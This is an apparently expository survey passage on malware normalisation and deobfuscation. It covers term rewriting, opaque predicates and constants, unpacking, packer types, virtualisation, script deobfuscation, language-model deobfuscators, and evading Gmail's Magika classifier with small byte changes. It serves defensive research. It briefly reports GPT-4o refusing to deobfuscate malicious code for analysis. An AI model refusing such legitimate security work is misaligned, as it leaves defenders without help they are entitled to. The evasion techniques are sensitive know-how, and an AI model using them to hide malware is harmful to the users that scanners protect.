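To test the graph comparison, the researchers searched 572 programs for 15,429 functions from ordinary Linux programs, which stood in for viruses. A stricter comparison of the code's bytes confirmed 96.5% of the 55,606 matches. The researchers inspected 50 of the unconfirmed matches by hand and found that 44 were equivalent or nearly so. Most of the clear errors involved very small graphs. These results show that the graph comparison is accurate on ordinary code, but the researchers did not measure how often the complete system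 would find a mutated virus scattered through a real program.

### Term rewriting

Neither of these normalisers guarantees that all variants of a virus will reach the same form. Walenstein and colleagues sought that guarantee, at least for viruses whose transformations an analyst has already worked out. They treated the transformations as a term rewriting system, a set of rules that each replace one expression with another. The virus turns short code sequences into long ones, so the normaliser applies the rules in reverse.

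The rewriting system must terminate and be confluent to give every input a single normal form. Termination means that no input allows an endless series of rule applications, and confluence means that the order in which the rules are applied doesn't affect the result.

Suppose that letters stand for instructions and that the normaliser has two rules, ab → c and bc → d. It can rewrite "abc" in two ways:

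- Applying ab → c to the first two letters gives "cc".
- Applying bc → d to the last two letters gives "ad".

No rule applies to "cc" or "ad", so "abc" has two normal forms and the system is not confluent. This happens because "ab" ends with the letter that "bc" begins with, so applying one rule removes the "b" that the other would match. Adding a third rule, ad → cc, resolves the conflict, because "abc" now becomes "cc" either directly or through "ad". The left sides have no other overlaps, so the system is confluent. It also terminates, because every rule reduces the number of a's and b's in the string.

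The procedure for adding such rules is called completion. Its best-known version, by Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix, finds overlaps between the rules, rewrites each overlap both ways and adds a rule if the results differ. The direction of the new rule matters because adding cc → ad instead would allow "ccc" to become either "adc" or "cad", which would require another rule. Each new rule can create further overlaps, so completion may never finish.

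Termination is easier to ensure. Walenstein and colleagues reversed the rules where necessary so that each one produces a shorter sequence, or one of the same length that comes earlier in a fixed order. Only finitely many such sequences exist for any program, so the rewriting has to stop.

If completion succeeds and the recorded rules and their conditions are correct, the analyst has an exact normaliser for that virus. Checking a condition, such as whether the program still needs a register's contents, can be slow or impossible.

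#### When completion fails

An analyst can stop a completion procedure that runs too long and use the incomplete set of rules. The normaliser still terminates, but it is only approximate, since variants of one virus may end in different forms. A scanner then needs a signature for each form, or a comparison that tolerates small differences. The analyst can also add rules by hand until the variants seem to reduce to one form.

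Walenstein and colleagues tried both methods on 26 variants of W32.Evol from six generations. They extracted 55 rules from the virus, all but five of which overlapped with others. Their first prototype used these rules without completion. It did not check conditions either, but applied rules that had none before rules that had one. Its output was still similar for all variants:

| Generation | Average length before (lines) | Average length after (lines) | In common with the normalised original |
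|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,182 | 2,167 | 100% |
| Second | 3,257 | 2,167 | 100% |
| Fourth | 5,788 | 2,183 | 99.27% |
| Sixth | 8,455 | 2,204 | 98.32% |

The second prototype also had rules that the researchers added by hand. It turned all 26 variants into the same 2,166 lines. Normalising a variant took 2.5 to 11.2 seconds with the first prototype and about as long with the second.

Neither prototype checked conditions, so the first applied rules wrongly in two places and the second in three, and their output was not exactly equivalent to the virus. Walenstein and colleagues thought this would rarely matter to a scanner, since a harmless program that differs from W32.Evol in only three lines is very unlikely to exist. An attacker has more reason to exploit incomplete rules, by designing a virus whose transformation rules are hard to complete. Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2008)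 later proved that no algorithm can construct a normaliser for every virus, even when the analyst knows all the rules.

The method also requires an analyst to study each metamorphic engine, the part of the virus that rewrites its code, and does not work against unknown engines. Walenstein and colleagues considered this acceptable because engines are difficult to write, change slowly and are often reused in several viruses. They argued that general normalisers have a worse weakness, because an attacker who knows a normaliser's simplifications can easily choose transformations that it misses.

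### Why no normaliser works for all programs

However many rules a normaliser for program code has, some attacks will defeat it. Suppose N were an exact normaliser for all programs. Then an algorithm could tell whether any two programs behave alike by normalising both and comparing the results. No algorithm can do this for every pair of programs, so N cannot exist. To see why, take any program P, and let Q be a program that runs P silently and then prints "done". Let R be a program that runs for ever and prints nothing. Q and R behave alike exactly when P never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every P.

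This proof leaves open whether a normaliser can handle the programs attackers actually write. Bruschi and colleagues argued that it often can, because metamorphic malware has to be able to process its own code. But that restriction doesn't apply to an obfuscator outside the malware, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that most malware writers use external tools.

Such tools can insert opaque predicates, conditions whose outcome is known when they are inserted but is hard for an analyser to determine. A simple one tests whether x(x + 1) is odd. The product is always even because one of any two consecutive integers is even, but an analyser that cannot establish this must allow for both outcomes. Opaque predicates can defeat the removal of superfluous jumps. If an attacker places a never-executed instruction directly before the target of such a jump, the control-flow graph gains a false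 fall-through edge. The invariant then appears to hold, so the normaliser keeps the jump.

#### Opaque constants

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) extended the idea from conditions to numbers. An opaque constant is code that always computes the same number, but in a way that hides the number from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. If the number is the destination of a jump, the analyser cannot complete the control-flow graph. If it is an address in memory, the analyser cannot tell which data an instruction changes, and so cannot tell whether the instruction is junk.

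Their strongest version relies on 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to determine whether any choice of true and false satisfies all clauses at once. With two variables per clause, a small example is:

(p or q), (p or not q), (not p or q), (not p or not q)

Each of the four possible choices for p and q makes one clause false, so no choice satisfies the whole list. A program that tests these clauses on random values will always find a false one, and can use that fixed outcome to produce a 0. It needs only one false clause, which took fewer than seven tests on average to find, even with long formulas. A static analyser has to solve the formula to establish the outcome for all values.

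Some opaque constants are still easy to analyse. 3SAT is hard in the worst case, but many formulas are easy to solve, and heuristic attacks aimed at such constructions can defeat them with high probability. An analyser could also run the code on a few random values and assume that a result which never changes is constant. Moser and colleagues countered this by including some formulas that have a solution, which the program supplies at the right moment.

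They applied their methods to three worms that all the tested scanners had recognised. Kaspersky and Ikarus then missed all three, while McAfee and AntiVir each missed one. McAfee and AntiVir caught the other two with signatures that matched data, which an attacker could also change. A research detector that looked for self-copying behaviour rather than fixed bytes also missed all three.

The obfuscation made programs larger and slower, but to a degree that a malware writer could accept. With the simpler constants, the code of Linux programs grew by 237% on average, and demanding programs ran about 50% slower. Large 3SAT formulas sometimes made the code 30 times as big. Of 774 obfuscated Linux programs, only 11 crashed in manual tests.

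A scanner that treats signs of heavy obfuscation as suspicious may also flag legitimate software that companies have obfuscated to protect it from copying. Moser and colleagues instead recommended dynamic analysis, which runs the program and records what it does. Once the program has computed an opaque constant, the analyser can read its value.

### What later tools recovered

Many later tools combine static and dynamic analysis. Udupa, Debray and Madou found in *Deobfuscation* (2005) that simple combinations of the two could undo much of the obfuscation designed to resist static analysis. *LOOP* (Ming and colleagues, 2015) detects opaque predicates in a recorded run of a program. It turns the conditions along the path into formulas and uses a constraint solver to check whether they could ever have come out differently.

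Virtualisation is a stronger form of obfuscation. It translates a program into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter to run them. A scanner that examines the file finds the interpreter but not the original code. In *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Obfuscated Software*, Coogan, Lu and Debray recorded a run of the program and selected the instructions that affected its results. In *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code* (2015), Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues simplified programs without assuming any particular obfuscation. They could extract the internal logic of programs protected by Themida, a commercial tool that had defeated earlier methods.

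Virtualisation by commercial obfuscators remains difficult to undo automatically. According to *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026), tools that model one virtual machine in detail fail on others, while tools that assume nothing about the machine recover too little to be useful.

Exact normal forms are possible for some narrower kinds of obfuscation. One kind replaces simple arithmetic with a mixture of arithmetic and bitwise operations, for example

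(u xor v) + 2 × (u and v) in place of u + v.

*TraceLift* (Fu and Gao, 2026) reverses this with an existing method called SiMBA. Two linear expressions, such as those above, are equal for all inputs if they are equal whenever each variable's bits are all zeros or all ones, which represent 0 and −1 as signed integers. Both expressions above give 0 if u and v are both 0, −1 if exactly one of them is −1, and −2 if both are. They are therefore equal for all values of u and v, and SiMBA can reduce them to the same form.

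Fu and Gao combined this with a large language model, an AI system trained to produce text and code. They cite recent evaluations in which such models, given only obfuscated machine code, correctly reconstructed fewer than 17% of functions when one kind of obfuscation was used and none when four kinds were combined. Their system, TraceLift, first runs the program, records its instructions and removes those that do not affect the result. The model then writes a readable version, and TraceLift compares the two versions one loop iteration at a time to show the model where the first error occurs. With a small model, this raised the number of functions recovered from 0 to 11 out of 12. Fu and Gao checked the results on 100 new inputs per function and with proofs for inputs of fixed length.

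These functions were ciphers and hash functions, not complete malware, and a recorded run covers only the code that the program executed. A readable version also may not be canonical. If the model writes two correct versions of a function with different loops or variables, an analyst can understand both, but a signature for one may not match the other.

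## Unpacking executables and deobfuscating scripts

A packed program is stored compressed or encrypted, together with a routine that restores it at run time. A disassembler can read the routine, but the rest of the file is data until the routine has processed it, so rules for removing jumps and junk code have very few instructions to work on.

If a defender recognises the packer, a dedicated tool can sometimes reverse it without running the file. But many malware writers avoid well-known packers. Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, in *SoK* (2015), cite reports that 35% of packed malware uses a packing routine written by the malware's author. No list of rules covers encryption the defender has never seen. The file has to contain the routine that reverses the encryption, though, because otherwise the victim's computer could not run the program. A general unpacker therefore runs that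 routine to unpack the file, usually in an emulator.

Even static methods end up running the unpacking routine. In *Automatic Static Unpacking of Malware Binaries* (2009), Coogan, Debray and colleagues find the routine by analysing the file without running it, but they then extract the routine and execute it inside their own tool.

### Run, record, stop and rebuild

The Netsky example that Christodorescu and colleagues used for reordered code is itself an unpacking routine. Its instruction "xor [edi], 1" flips the last bit of each byte in a block of data, and the program then jumps to the start of the block. The block begins with these six bytes, in hexadecimal:

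8c 84 d9 ff fe fe

Flipping the last bit of each one gives

8d 85 d8 fe ff ff

which is the machine code for the virus's first instruction. A signature for that instruction cannot match the file, but it can match the memory once the loop has finished.

The unpacking algorithm of 2005 works as follows:

1. Run the program in an emulator. Whenever an instruction writes to memory, record the address and the value, and discard any older record for that address.
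2. Before each instruction, check whether its address is in the record. If it is, the program is about to execute code that it wrote itself, so stop.
3. Copy the program file and insert the recorded values at every address that belongs to the file's own area of memory. Ignore writes to other areas, such as the stack, which hold temporary data.
4. Set the entry point of the copy, where execution begins, to the address at which the emulator stopped.
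5. Repeat with the copy, because the restored code may be another packed program. If a run ends without reaching written memory, return the file unchanged.

Step 2 needs no knowledge of the packer. But in the last round, when nothing packed remains, the emulator stops only when the program ends, which may take hours for an ordinary program. Christodorescu and colleagues had no automatic test for whether a file was still packed. They suggested measuring how random its bytes are, since compressed data is more random than code.

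#### Two assumptions

The algorithm's first assumption is that newly written code never overwrites existing code. If a program decrypts one function, runs it, and then decrypts the next function into the same place, each round captures the function in memory at the time, so the final file contains only the last one. Christodorescu and colleagues considered such programs rare and left them out.

The second assumption is that the unpacked code does not depend on the program's inputs or on the computer it runs on. The researchers argued that malware has to carry everything it needs, because its author is not there to provide input when a victim opens it. But the author can make the decryption key depend on the date or the computer's name, so that an emulator with different settings recovers either nothing or meaningless bytes. The author can also send input remotely. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues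 mention malware that unpacks the code for each of its capabilities separately, for instance when a server sends the matching command.

#### Results on seven packers

Christodorescu and colleagues packed several versions of the Netsky and Beagle viruses with seven common packers, which gave 90 files. They then scanned the files before and after unpacking:

| Scanner | Detected when packed | Detected after unpacking |
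|---|---|---|
| Norton AntiVirus | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| McAfee VirusScan | 57.8% | 94.4% |
| Sophos Anti-Virus | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| ClamAV | 28.9% | 82.2% |

Unpacking helped every scanner, but unlike the removal of jumps and junk, it did not bring any of them to 100% detection. Some signatures depended on the entry point, which was wrong in the rebuilt file if the packer had added repair code that ran before the original program. When the researchers corrected the entry point by hand, the scanners recognised those files. ClamAV also lacked signatures for some of the unpacked viruses, and a signature taken from a packed file no longer matches once a normaliser has unpacked the file.

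The rebuilt files generally could not run, because most packers replace the import table, the list of system functions that a program calls. This did not affect the four scanners, but it matters to analysts, who learn a lot from those calls. According to *Obfuscation Resilient Executable Payload Extraction* (2021), packers now commonly hide the function names, so that even after unpacking, a disassembler cannot show which functions the malware uses.

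### How real packers behave

Later unpackers detect new code in different ways. PolyUnpack compares the instructions that run with those a disassembler found in the file. Renovo follows every instruction in an emulator and saves the memory each time another layer of code appears. OmniUnpack monitors whole pages of memory, which is faster, and calls a virus scanner when new code is ready to run.

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues argued that such tools often rely on four assumptions: that the whole original program is in memory at some moment, that the last layer contains it, that the packer has finished when the program starts, and that everything happens in one process. To find out how often these hold, they recorded the execution of 685 files made with off-the-shelf packers and 7,729 malware samples from 2007 to 2014 that seemed to use custom ones. Of the malware samples, 6,088 did unpack code.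 The researchers sorted the packers into six types:

| Type | How the packer restores the program | Off-the-shelf | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores everything, then starts the program | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Several layers, each of which unpacks the next | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Several layers, with jumps back to earlier ones | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | As above, but parts of the packer keep running alongside the program | 12.6% | 13.8% |
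| V | Restores each piece of the program when it is needed | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | As type V, but packs each piece again after use | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Only type V and VI packers never have the whole program in memory at once, and together they made up about 1% of the custom packers. For the rest, a memory snapshot at the right moment would be enough, but that moment is hard to find. In 14% of the custom-packed samples, the last layer did not contain the original program, so an unpacker that waits for the last layer would extract the wrong code. One file made with the commercial packer ACProtect had 216 layers, with the original program in the second and the packer's own defences in the others.

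Armadillo, another commercial product, has a type VI setting that uses two processes. The first makes the second's memory pages non-executable, so any attempt to run code on a page causes an error. The first process then decrypts that page. An analyst therefore has to take many memory snapshots and join them, and code that never runs stays encrypted.

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found no trend towards more complex packers over the seven years. They suspected that malware writers didn't need them, since type III may already be enough against automatic scanners. The shares are approximate because the researchers selected the malware partly by how random its bytes were, which excludes packers that disguise that randomness, and because they could check their method for separating the program from the packer only by hand, on examples.

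### When the original code never appears

The study left out virtualisation, which defeats unpacking because the program's original instructions never reach memory. A snapshot contains only the interpreter and the translated program.

Coogan and colleagues reasoned in 2011 that malware can do harm only through system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. So they recorded a run and worked backwards from the arguments of each call, keeping only the instructions that produced those values. Suppose a program adds two registers to get an address, loads a number from that address and prints it. An ordinary dependence analysis keeps the instructions that helped compute the address as well as those that produced the number, and in a virtualised program that includes most of the interpreter. Coogan and colleagues ignored how the address was computed and looked for the instruction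 that last wrote the number there. They recovered branches and function calls in separate steps.

Two of their test programs, one that computes a factorial and one that computes an MD5 checksum, show how much depends on the obfuscator:

| Program | Obfuscator | Instructions run, original | Instructions run, obfuscated | Instructions kept | Original instructions recovered | Added instructions removed |
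|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial | VMProtect | 92 | 15,365 | 222 | 58.7% | 99.0% |
| Factorial | CodeVirtualizer | 92 | 172,249 | 48,720 | 60.9% | 71.7% |
| MD5 | VMProtect | 2,257 | 77,219 | 5,347 | 75.3% | 95.1% |
| MD5 | CodeVirtualizer | 2,257 | 5,732,714 | 2,613,431 | 93.0% | 54.4% |

CodeVirtualizer resisted the analysis better because it ties the program to the interpreter. Where the program needs the number 1, for example, the obfuscated version may use a variable that it has already raised and lowered many times. The analysis then treats all those changes as relevant. Coogan and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could extend this until almost nothing could be removed. The MD5 program also needed about an hour of simplification by hand. The scores compare only the kinds of instruction, not the registers or values they use.

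A recorded run also covers only one path through the program. *Pushan* (Sudhir, Basque and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that prints "Correct!" if the hash of its input equals a certain number and "Wrong!" otherwise. A run with any ordinary input misses the "Correct!" branch. Earlier tools tried to compute an input that would reach it, which here means reversing the hash. A standard solver failed to reverse it in three hours, even on the unprotected program.

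Pushan avoids the problem by working out only where each jump could lead, not which input would take it there. It identifies each block of interpreter code by its address and the interpreter's current position in the invented program. The block that performs additions therefore appears in the control-flow graph once for every addition in the original program. Pushan emulates each block in this graph at most once, so the number of paths does not explode. It then removes the interpreter's own operations and translates the result into readable code similar to C.

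Pushan recovered complete graphs for 988 of 1,000 programs protected with the academic obfuscator Tigress, while the best earlier tool did so for 68. On 28 programs protected with VMProtect or Themida, the recovered graph was identical to the original in 17 cases and similar in the others. This is strong progress for analysts, but a signature that needs an exact match would still miss the other 11. Sudhir and colleagues assume that ordinary packing has already been removed, so Pushan has to run after an unpacker.

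### Classifying files without unpacking them

Running every file takes a lot of computation, and some companies sell scanners that apply machine learning to the file as it is. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), tested what such classifiers learn from packed files. They collected 392,168 Windows programs, most of which they packed themselves so that they would know which packer each used.

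When researchers trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, it learned to detect packing. It learned to distinguish between packers when they used different ones for the malware and the harmless programs. Commercial products seemed to have the same fault. The researchers packed 613 programs from a new copy of Windows 10 with Themida, which legitimate companies use to protect their software. At least five of six machine-learning scanners classified 553 of them as malicious.

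Treating every packed file as malware is unworkable because, in data from a security company, up to half of harmless files were packed, as were about 75% of malicious ones.

The classifier did better when the harmless and malicious files in its training set were packed with the same packers. Its error rates stayed fairly low because packers leave some of the original file intact, such as headers in the section for icons and other resources. These traces help a classifier even though they may be unrelated to what the program does. They also differ between packers. When the researchers left one packer at a time out of the training set, the classifier wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless files packed with tElock, 47% of those packed with PECompact and 83% of those packed with kkrunchy. A classifier trained on all the laboratory's packers missed 42% of the packed malware that the company had collected.

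Finally, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program with AES, a standard cipher. The classifier could not distinguish harmless from malicious files at all, even after training on files from that packer. Classifiers newer than those of 2020 would fail too, because good encryption leaves no pattern for any model to learn unless the model or an earlier step decrypts the file.

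### Scripts

Much malware arrives as a script in PowerShell, the command language of Windows, or in JavaScript. An interpreter reads a script's text directly, so obfuscation works on the text. A script can break a command into pieces and join them, encode it, or build a second script and run that. In the harmless JavaScript example below, "atob" decodes Base64 (a way of writing data in letters and digits), "eval" runs text as code, and "alert" shows a message.

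| Step | Script after the step |
|---|---|
| None (as received) | eval(atob("YWxlcnQo" + "MSsyKQ==")) |
| Join the constant strings | eval(atob("YWxlcnQoMSsyKQ==")) |
| Decode the constant | eval("alert(1+2)") |
| Unwrap the layer | alert(1+2) |
| Do the arithmetic | alert(3) |

Each step replaces an expression with its value, which is safe only if the value is always the same. The script could have replaced "atob" with a function of its own a few lines earlier, and the deobfuscator would then decode the string wrongly. If part of the string comes from the date or a web page, the deobfuscator has no constant to evaluate. It has to stop there or run the script, which raises the same difficulties as it does for packed programs.

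A defender can also wait for the script to unwrap itself, since the interpreter has to receive each layer as text it can run. On Windows, PowerShell passes this text to the installed virus scanner through the Antimalware Scan Interface just before running it. The script is then on the computer it was meant for, so a key that depends on that computer will be correct. However, earlier layers have already run by the time the scanner receives a later one, and the scanner receives only the layers the script reaches. The last layer may also still contain broken-up strings and meaningless variable names.

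Automatic tools do not yet fully deobfuscate malicious scripts. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) describes how researchers prepared a collection of real PowerShell malware by running two widely used tools and then cleaning up by hand whatever remained obfuscated. One researcher judged whether the result fitted the rest of the script and its malicious purpose. The researchers dropped thirteen scripts that they still could not deobfuscate, leaving 817. A scanner cannot drop such files because it has to return some verdict on each one.

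### Language models as deobfuscators

Large language models can often infer the purpose of a confusing script, which makes them attractive for deobfuscation that rule-based tools can't complete. But a model writes new code instead of applying a rule, with no guarantee that the new code behaves like the original.

*JsDeObsBench* (2025) measured this on JavaScript. On malicious scripts, Codestral had the best score for syntax, producing valid code 92.8% of the time. DeepSeek-Coder had the best score for correct behaviour, at only 25.01%. The second figure is less certain, because the researchers had no test cases to check whether the rewritten malware still worked. But they too concluded that the models had trouble preserving meaning. The models simplified code better than conventional tools, scoring 28.85% higher on average. Readable but wrong output may be worse than none, because an analyst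 has no reason to doubt it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did badly for another reason: its safety filter rejected requests to deobfuscate malicious code. A scanner that depended on such a model would fail on the malicious files it was meant to examine. Conventional tools did not refuse to process malware.

These models are more than a year old, and current ones are far better at programming, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could achieve today. Even so, the output still needs to be checked.

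One way to limit the damage is to have the model write the unpacker instead of the unpacked program. The security company Gen Digital tried this by giving a model disassembler output and asking for a function that decrypts the hidden data. If the function is wrong, the result will usually be gibberish rather than a plausible but false program. Gen Digital considered this the riskier of two designs because the model might invent details or introduce new vulnerabilities, and suggested running the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do.

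Language models can also help after another tool has recovered the code. Sudhir and colleagues used Pushan on a program protected with VMProtect, then had a language model simplify the recovered code. The program had been on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, since 2018, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had analysed it thoroughly before.

### Attacks on the unpacker

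An adaptive attacker can attack the software that removes the packing. The easiest way is to make the program behave differently under observation. An emulator never perfectly copies a real computer, and Aghakhani and colleagues report that malware usually checks for signs of one. Coogan and colleagues also mention "time bombs" and "logic bombs", which wait for a date or some other condition. If such a program simply exits, the 2005 algorithm returns the file unchanged, as it does for a program that was never packed.

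Waiting also works because scanners cannot spend long on each file. VirusTotal received over 680,000 new files a day in the period that Aghakhani and colleagues describe. At ten seconds each, about the speed of the 2005 prototype, those files would keep 79 emulators running continuously. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes per file, which could occupy more than 14,000 emulators.

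A scanner that emulates files therefore needs a time limit, which an attacker can exhaust by putting a long, pointless calculation before the unpacking routine. Christodorescu and colleagues pointed out that their algorithm needs no preset limit, because it stops as soon as the program runs code it has written. But it still has to execute the calculation first. When time runs out, the scanner must either let the file through or block something that may be harmless, as an overloaded traffic normaliser must.

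Unpackers can also contain exploitable bugs. They read lengths, offsets and compressed data that the attacker chose, and an unpacker that uses a false length without checking it may write outside the memory allocated for the output. The attacker may then take control of the scanner, which often has more rights than the user who received the file. Aghakhani and colleagues note that analysing untrusted programs as they run requires either access to the operating system's kernel, which exposes more of the system to attack, or a virtual machine, which takes a lot of computing power.

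#### Sending a file to the wrong analyser

Before a scanner can unpack or deobfuscate a file, it has to identify the file's type. PDFs, zip archives and Windows programs each need different software to take them apart. If an attacker can get a PDF sent to the analyser for Windows programs, the right unpacker never processes it.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied this in Gmail. Gmail first compares an attachment with known signatures, then determines its type and sends it to a specialised scanner. Magika, a neural network that helps determine the type, reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, the middle and the end. Google credits Magika with sending 11% more files to its specialised document scanners. But Google had published the same model that Gmail used, so an attacker could study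 an exact copy.

The researchers used the copy to calculate which bytes to change, choosing only bytes that do not affect how the file works, such as those in PDF comments or in file names in a zip archive. Across seven common formats, Magika misidentified 90% of the files when at most 13 bytes were changed, and all of them when there was no limit.

The 90% applies to Magika alone, and Gmail also uses file extensions. It blocks ".exe" files at once and appears to send ".pdf" files straight to the PDF scanner, however Magika would classify them. To test whether malware could get through the complete system, Nasr and colleagues chose one malicious PDF that popular virus scanners did not recognise, altered it to mislead Magika and older file-type tools, and removed its extension. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. The file still opened in the PDF viewer of Ubuntu, a Linux system,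 but victims on other systems might have to restore the extension first. The experiment shows that malware could get through Gmail this way, but not how often it would have done so.

Google has since protected Magika against this attack by scrambling the input with a single round of AES, under a secret key, before the network processes it. An attacker who had trained 512 models with other keys then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Keeping a retrained model secret was not enough, because attackers can train similar models themselves and look for changes that mislead all of them. Training on altered files made Magika less accurate on normal ones.

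This is almost the opposite of normalisation, because the scrambling leaves equivalent files different and depends on a secret key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system could still defeat the model, and that changing many bytes, even at random, sometimes defeats it too.

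## Training and testing a classifier on normalised inputs

Before a file reaches a classifier, a normaliser could remove the kind of harmless byte change that misled Magika. By 2022, network security had used normalisation for two decades, but it was still unclear whether it would make learned classifiers more robust and how much it would reduce their accuracy. Wang and colleagues studied both questions with a method they called normalize-and-predict, which trains and runs the classifier only on canonical forms.

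### The relational adversary

Much of the research on attacks against classifiers concerns images. It usually assumes that the attacker may change an image only slightly, so that nobody notices, and sets a numerical limit, such as the largest permitted change to any pixel. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) that such a limit makes little sense for malware, because the victim never looks at the file's bytes. The attacker can double the size of a program or replace half its library calls, as long as the program still works.

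Wang and colleagues therefore define the attacker by the kinds of change permitted, not by their size. As before, R is the set of pairs (x, z) in which a single permitted change turns x into z. Write x →* z if some sequence of permitted changes leads from x to z. The sequence can have any length, including zero. The inputs that the attacker can make from x are then

T(x) = {z : x →* z}

and a relational adversary is an attacker who may replace x with any member of T(x). This attacker knows the classifier, its parameters and the normaliser. The defender, for their part, knows R. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody can formally evaluate a defence against an unknown set of attacks. It is still a strong assumption, because the defender has to list in advance every change that attackers will use.

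A classifier f is robust at x if f(z) = f(x) for every z in T(x). Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs at which it is both robust and correct.

### The training objective

Training adjusts a classifier to make its loss ℓ small, where the loss measures how badly the classifier's answer for an input fits the correct label y. Ordinary training, adversarial training and normalize-and-predict differ in the inputs they use:

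| Method | Training | Answer for a new input x |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | min over f of Σ ℓ(f, x, y) | f*(x) |
| Adversarial training | min over f of max over A of Σ ℓ(f, A(x), y) | f*(x) |
| Normalize-and-predict | min over f of Σ ℓ(f, N(x), y) | f*(N(x)) |

Each sum runs over the training examples, A is an attack that replaces x with a member of T(x), and f* is the trained classifier.

As with any detector, f* is certain to be robust at x if N maps every member of T(x) to the same form as x. This holds however well f* was trained and whichever algorithm the attacker uses to search T(x). Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, because it prepares the classifier for the variants that A found, and a different search may find others that still evade it.

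Normalize-and-predict also leaves the training procedure unchanged, so it works with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Standard adversarial training can't be used with random forests because they have no gradients, which measure how a small change in a parameter or input affects the loss.

### Why adversarial training is expensive here

The "max" in adversarial training requires the defender to find, for each training example, the variant that the current classifier handles worst. The defender has to repeat this search as the classifier changes. If a program makes n library calls and each has k interchangeable versions, substitution alone gives kⁿ variants, or about 3.5 billion for 20 calls with three versions each.

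Wang and colleagues prove that finding the worst variant is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof starts from a standard problem in checking hardware and software, that of deciding whether a system can get from its starting state to a bad state through permitted steps. They treat the states as inputs and the steps as permitted changes, and set the loss to 1 for bad states and 0 for all others. The largest loss the attacker can cause is then 1 exactly when a bad state is reachable, so any general method of finding the worst variant would also solve the reachability problem.

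This result concerns the worst case, and the corresponding problem for small changes to images is also NP-hard. But with images, researchers can use gradients to find a damaging change quickly on a graphics processor. Program transformations work on source code, so they run on ordinary processors, and the attacker also has to check that each result is still a valid program.

Normalisation can also be hard, since no normaliser is exact for all programs. *Robustness against Relational Adversary* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020), a preprint of the same work, shows that it need not be harder than finding the worst variant when every permitted change is reversible. All members of an equivalence class can then be changed into the same set of inputs, so for a given model and label they share the same worst variant, provided that ties are always broken the same way. That variant can serve as the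 canonical form.

### When robustness costs accuracy

A classifier is robust everywhere exactly when it gives x and z the same answer for every pair (x, z) in R. This requires no loss of accuracy if x and z always have the same correct label. Permitted changes do not alter a program's behaviour, so it may seem that the labels could never differ.

In a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues' preprint, some zip tools look the same to a classifier as certain ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The makers of the zip tools secretly agree to add a pattern that doesn't affect how the tools work. A file with the pattern is then almost certainly a zip tool, until the ransomware makers discover the pattern and copy it.

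Suppose 70% of these files are ransomware without the pattern and 30% are zip tools with it. A classifier that relies on the pattern has 100% accuracy without an attack, but its robust accuracy is zero because adding or removing the pattern changes its output on any file. A classifier that ignores the pattern does best by labelling every file as ransomware, which is right 70% of the time with or without an attack. Training on normalised files produces this second classifier, because normalisation removes the pattern. Ordinary accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, but robust accuracy rises from zero to 70%, the highest any classifier could achieve on these files.

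Changes that work in only one direction are more troublesome. Suppose the attacker can turn x into either z₁ or z₂ but cannot turn either of those into anything else. For example, x might be a general piece of code and z₁ and z₂ two completed versions with different purposes. The preprint gives these probabilities:

| Input | Probability | What the attacker can turn it into |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.02 | z₁ or z₂ |
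| z₁ | 0.49 | nothing else |
| z₂ | 0.49 | nothing else |

Suppose x, z₁ and z₂ all have different correct labels. A classifier that is robust everywhere must give x the same label as both z₁ and z₂. That label is correct for at most one of the three, so the classifier's accuracy is at most 0.49. A classifier that labels z₁ and z₂ correctly is robust at both, since the attacker cannot change them. It fails under attack only on x, which makes up 2% of inputs, so its robust accuracy is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

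With only two labels, such as malicious and harmless, x must share a label with z₁ or z₂. The classifier that is robust everywhere then reaches 0.51, which is hardly better.

### Connected components and equivalence groups

The normaliser in the preprint aims for robustness everywhere. Imagine a graph in which each input is a point and each permitted change is an arrow from one point to another. A connected component is a set of points that the arrows link together, ignoring their direction. The normaliser maps every input in a component to the same member of it. The best accuracy that a classifier can then achieve is

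Acc* = Σ over components C of max over labels l of P(x is in C and has label l),

because it has to choose one label for each component and does best with the most common one. A new arrow can join two components but can never split one. Each further attack that the defender prepares for therefore lowers Acc* or leaves it the same.

In the example with x, z₁ and z₂, all three inputs are in one component, so Acc* is 0.49. One-way changes can also produce much larger components. If an attacker can add any library call to any program, every program can become one that makes every possible call. All programs are then in a single component, so the normaliser gives them the same form and the classifier cannot tell them apart.

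The final paper merges fewer inputs. It uses the equivalence classes defined earlier, so x and z are in the same group only if x →* z and z →* x. The inputs x, z₁ and z₂ are therefore in three separate groups. The normaliser leaves them as they are, and a classifier can still reach 0.98. Zip tools with and without the secret pattern form one group, so the normaliser removes the pattern.

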